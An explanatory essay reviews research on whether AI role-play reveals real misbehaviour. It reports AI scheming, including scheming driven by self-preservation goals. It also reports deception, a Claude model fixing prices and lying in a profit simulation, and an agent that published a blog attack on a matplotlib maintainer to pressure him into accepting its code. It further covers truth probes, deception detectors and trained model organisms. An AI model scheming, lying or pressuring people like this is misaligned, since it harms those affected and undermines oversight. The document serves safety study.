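When a model plays a fraudster convincingly, a tester learns that it can write such a character. To conclude that the model would also commit fraud unprompted, the tester has to assume that a model able to portray fraud is inclined to commit it, and that it would behave the same way without being asked.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model's skill at playing an unpleasant character doesn't show that the network has an agenda of its own. Marks and colleagues give an example from a chat model, Claude Opus 4. They started its reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about an AI that takes over the world, and Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded making them, so the model probably filled in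 a plausible secret for an AI character.

What a model learns from training on a behaviour also depends on whether the prompts asked for it. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. Similarly, training models on insecure code doesn't make them misbehave more widely if the prompts asked for insecure code.

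*SchemeArena* gives more direct evidence about what agents do without being asked. Giving an agent a long-term goal, such as preserving itself, increased scheming more than any other factor, and the increase was sharp in all five agents tested. But some scheming remained when the prompt contained no such goal, no hint and no pressure. Requests and instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

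Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given both a long-term goal and a light hint. Because scheming was already known to be possible in these scenarios, the rates don't estimate how often models scheme in everyday use, and the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

It can also be unclear whether a behaviour was prompted. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a conversation gradually adds to or replaces the developer's description of a character, so a user can lead a chatbot into a different role without meaning to. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The user may not have asked for a menacing machine, but such machines are common in fiction. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions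 of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse.

A convincing performance in role-play is a reason to investigate further, because it shows that the model can produce the behaviour and that an unlucky conversation or a change in training might bring it out. To find out how likely that is, researchers have to observe the model when nobody has asked for the behaviour, since its predictions about itself are unreliable.

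### Acting and deceiving

Some researchers want to build a deception detector, a tool that recognises when a model is trying to mislead someone even if its words look innocent. To test it, they need examples in which they know whether the model was deceptive or honest. Models seldom deceive people on demand as the Assistant, so researchers often give them a fictional role that calls for lying.

Role-play is a fair test of a lie-detection tool only if the model in the role is really deceiving someone, or if whatever the tool detects in an acted lie is also present in a real one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers can't yet establish either.

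The relevant risk is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Animals show simpler kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's is to make the target sceptical and see whether the behaviour changes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that works on it may not work on a model that plans its lies.

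Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest. One prompt in MASK, a widely used test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and is the only one who knows about an incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply began "I snap to attention" and went on to describe the agent's face and voice, as a short story would. Like an actor who says something false on stage, Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone.

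Smith and colleagues tested whether models found these situations believable by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to meet each prompt in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real software developers. When asked who had probably written a prompt, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts but rarely for the developers' prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking these questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the results don't show that Gemini noticed this while it was playing the agent.

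A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a false statement may be honest. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so and was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once a user told it to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled every false claim about its identity a lie would miss the difference between these situations.

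Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but the model was only acting in 60 of them and was trying to mislead someone in the other 40. A perfect deception detector would flag only those 40 and score 40%, while a detector that responded only to acting would flag the other 60 and score 60%.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to detect statements that a model knows to be false. This avoids judging the model's intentions, but it's unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a known falsehood. Another is to label transcripts by the model's written reasoning, which works fairly well today because current models usually have to write out a complicated deception to carry it out. But a detector tested only on such cases might be detecting talk of deception, and would then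 miss a model that deceived without writing about it.

Agents can provide better evidence of deception than chatbots. A chatbot may contradict itself, but it takes no other action that would show which statement it relies on. If an agent deletes a file and then reports having left it alone, its action contradicts its report. Even so, the agent may have learned to give reports that earn approval without planning to mislead anyone.

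Smith and colleagues rely mainly on argument and a few small experiments, so they don't show how often models in these tests are only acting. They argue that nobody can yet demonstrate that detectors trained on acted lies work on real ones, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. This lack of evidence matters if a developer is going to delay a product or trust a model because of a detector's reading.

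### When the labels are right but the probe is ambiguous

Correct labels don't solve the whole problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the truth is never in doubt, because the prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. In the main version, the prompt also assigns each value a letter, and these letters change every time so that the answer doesn't always involve the same one.

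Researchers often train a truth probe on examples where the model is honest, then apply it where the model might lie. In this game, that means training on allies and testing on rivals. But with an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these examples might have learned either one. Further testing on allies would not show which.

With a rival, the true value and the expected answer are opposites. Jayabahu measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the value is 1 than to a random case where it's 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the order is exactly reversed. For a probe trained only on allies and tested on rivals:

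AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

If the probe scores 0.1 for the truth, it scores 0.9 for the answer the model is supposed to give. The 0.1 alone does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

The table shows how well probes recovered the truth when five models answered rivals. Some models had learned through rewards to deceive, while others were only instructed to.

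| Model | Why it deceived | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral is the exception because it hadn't learned the game. It gave rivals the same value every time, and that value was false about half the time.

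Probes trained on both allies and rivals recovered the truth perfectly in all five cases, so the information was still there. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. Because the prompt states the secret, a probe might just be reading a copy of it. When an instructed Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe could still recover it, but only from the later layers. This makes copying a less likely explanation, but none of the models deceived reliably in this version of the game.

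The study also compared instructed deception, which is close to role-play, with deception learned through rewards. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a simpler version of the game, the probe trained on allies scored 0.000 for the truth when the model had learned to deceive through rewards, and between 0.985 and 0.998 when it was following an instruction to deceive. If this difference holds generally, testing a detector on instructed lies would be a poor test of whether it could catch learned ones.

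But the instructed Llama also lied less reliably, which could have caused the difference. Jayabahu found fairer comparisons only in other model families, where both versions always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals. In those families, both probes scored 0.000 just before the model answered, so the difference disappeared. A few words earlier, the probe's order was less reversed for the rewarded models than for the instructed ones, the opposite of the Llama result.

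Jayabahu describes this as a failure to reproduce the difference between the two kinds of deception, not as proof that they are the same. The result removes one reason to think acted lies are a bad substitute, but provides little evidence that they are a good one. All the answers were one character long, and a model rewarded for reporting the wrong digit may have learned a habit instead of a strategy.

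The remedy also brings back Smith and colleagues' problem, because training a probe on both honest and deceptive cases requires deceptive cases with reliable labels. A developer who suspects a model of lying but has never caught it wouldn't have any such cases.

### How natural a model organism is

Researchers can train a model organism to have the bad behaviour, instead of asking a model to act it out, and then test whether their tools find it. This is a fair test only if the organism is otherwise similar to the models people use. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that developers usually check only whether the behaviour is present. They propose also checking whether the organism has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and internal activity still look natural.

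They measure naturalness by comparing the organism with the original model in two ways:

- For written reasoning, both models solve the same maths problems. A judge sees a few examples from each and guesses which model wrote the rest. If the judge is right only about 50% of the time, the organism's reasoning looks natural.
- For internal activity, both models read 10,000 ordinary web passages. The researchers average the difference between their activity over the opening words and translate it into words. A judge counts how many of these are related to the planted behaviour. If none are, the organism's activity looks natural.

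They convert each result to a scale on which 1 means that the organism can't be told apart from the original.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 published organisms with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms had learned by imitating example answers. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, but the naturalness of their reasoning was only 46.7%. When Wang and colleagues retrained them on a better and a worse answer to each question, both measures improved significantly.

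Testing a safety tool on a damaged organism can make the tool look less useful than it might be on a healthy model. Wang and colleagues studied 19 organisms with harmless quirks, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool found more signs of the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and that reasoned more naturally (0.58).

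The effect doesn't always run in that direction. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be biased by a patient's sex, age or race when answering medical questions. A similar tool revealed more about racial bias in organisms that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less about sex bias in those that chatted better (−0.40). So when an organism is unnatural, researchers can't assume that their tool would do better on a real model, or that it would do worse.

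Some attempts to make an organism more normal had the opposite effect. Mixing ordinary chat examples into the training made the medical organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training with one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The most successful method was to average the trained model with the original:

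new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

For an organism with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong but moved the organism's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning back towards the original model's. The bias became too weak to count only when q was 0.6 or lower.

These measures don't assess motive. An organism could score 1 on all of them and still be carrying out a trained habit, so its deception might be unrealistic even if the model is otherwise realistic. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could train organisms to score well on the measures without making them more realistic. The links between naturalness and the tools' success are correlations, so they don't establish that naturalness affected that success.

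### When a model plays a good character well

Thousands of test conversations in which the Assistant is honest and kind do not by themselves show that the system is safe. The character might change in untested situations, it might not govern everything the system does, and it might cause harm even if it is well-meaning.

The character may well change. In the charter experiment, a small share of contrary examples overrode what a model had learned about its role. Instructions can also change how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues report a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. The essay *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* suggests one reason for this variation. People who rate replies during training are inconsistent, so they may reward several slightly different characters, and the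 prompt may then determine which one appears.

Researchers disagree about whether the character governs everything the system does. If the persona selection model fully explains the system's behaviour, making the system safe largely means making the character good. But if the language model has aims of its own, it may act as a good character only when those aims don't conflict with the role.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views between two extremes. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the model is like a neutral simulation and only the characters in it want anything.

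On the views in between, a good character can be part of a bad system in other ways. A simple mechanism might choose which character appears. Suppose Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020, and a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice never gets to answer, so the system misleads the user although neither character lies. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a sincere, helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. Until then, the Assistant would have no bad intentions for a test to find, because the change would come from the plot.

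### What evidence would settle it

If the model had aims of its own, as the shoggoth view holds, they should sometimes appear when it isn't writing as the Assistant. If it only simulates characters, as the operating system view holds, it should continue text outside a chat much as a base model does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format. As the operating system view predicts, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues regard such behaviour as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

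Another experiment is harder to interpret. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a probability puzzle that Claude likes and a harmful request that it strongly dislikes. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the model consistently favoured the task that Claude preferred, whereas the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

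Post-training had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. The model might also have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The result counts against the idea that a chat model is still a pure predictor of text, but it fits all three explanations.

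Evidence from inside models is similarly inconclusive. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotional content equally well in base models and in the chat models made from them. This supports the claim that post-training draws on what a model learned earlier. Other researchers have found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues add that the older features may be easier to interpret, which would make new ones look rarer than they are. Neither finding shows whether anything in the model has aims.

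Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse what a model already has, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A base model can already simulate people with goals, so adapting one of them is simpler than building a new kind of agent. But programs that learned chess and Go entirely through reinforcement learning pursue goals without having read about any characters. More reinforcement learning could therefore give a language model aims that belong to no character. It could also change the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the training text.

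Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They say that the persona account didn't become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but that it might in future. If a model's different characters all kept steering towards the same result, although none had a reason to want it, that would be stronger evidence for hidden aims. A long record of successful predictions based only on the Assistant's traits, including in situations unlike its training, would be stronger evidence against them. Both extremes predict a good performance in ordinary conversations, so observing one can't distinguish between them.

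### Characters with tools

Whether a model means to deceive or is only playing a part matters less once it can act. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can affect the real world in either case. For example, a person tricked into sending money still loses it.

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

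The Shamblog reports that the person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the operator claimed he neither requested the post nor read it before it was published. His messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He also published the file that defined the agent's personality, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked.

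The main evidence that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh is the operator's account, which may not be reliable because the operator is anonymous and has a reason to avoid blame. If the account is true, the agent may have been playing a wronged programmer, a role it could have learned from the many arguments online. Or it may have been trying to get its code accepted by any means it had. In either case, the post was public and named a real person, and the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

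A safety test for an agent should cover what the agent publishes, spends, changes and deletes, as well as how its character comes across. Limits on those actions can also reduce harm without anyone having to decide whether the character, the model or the plot was responsible.
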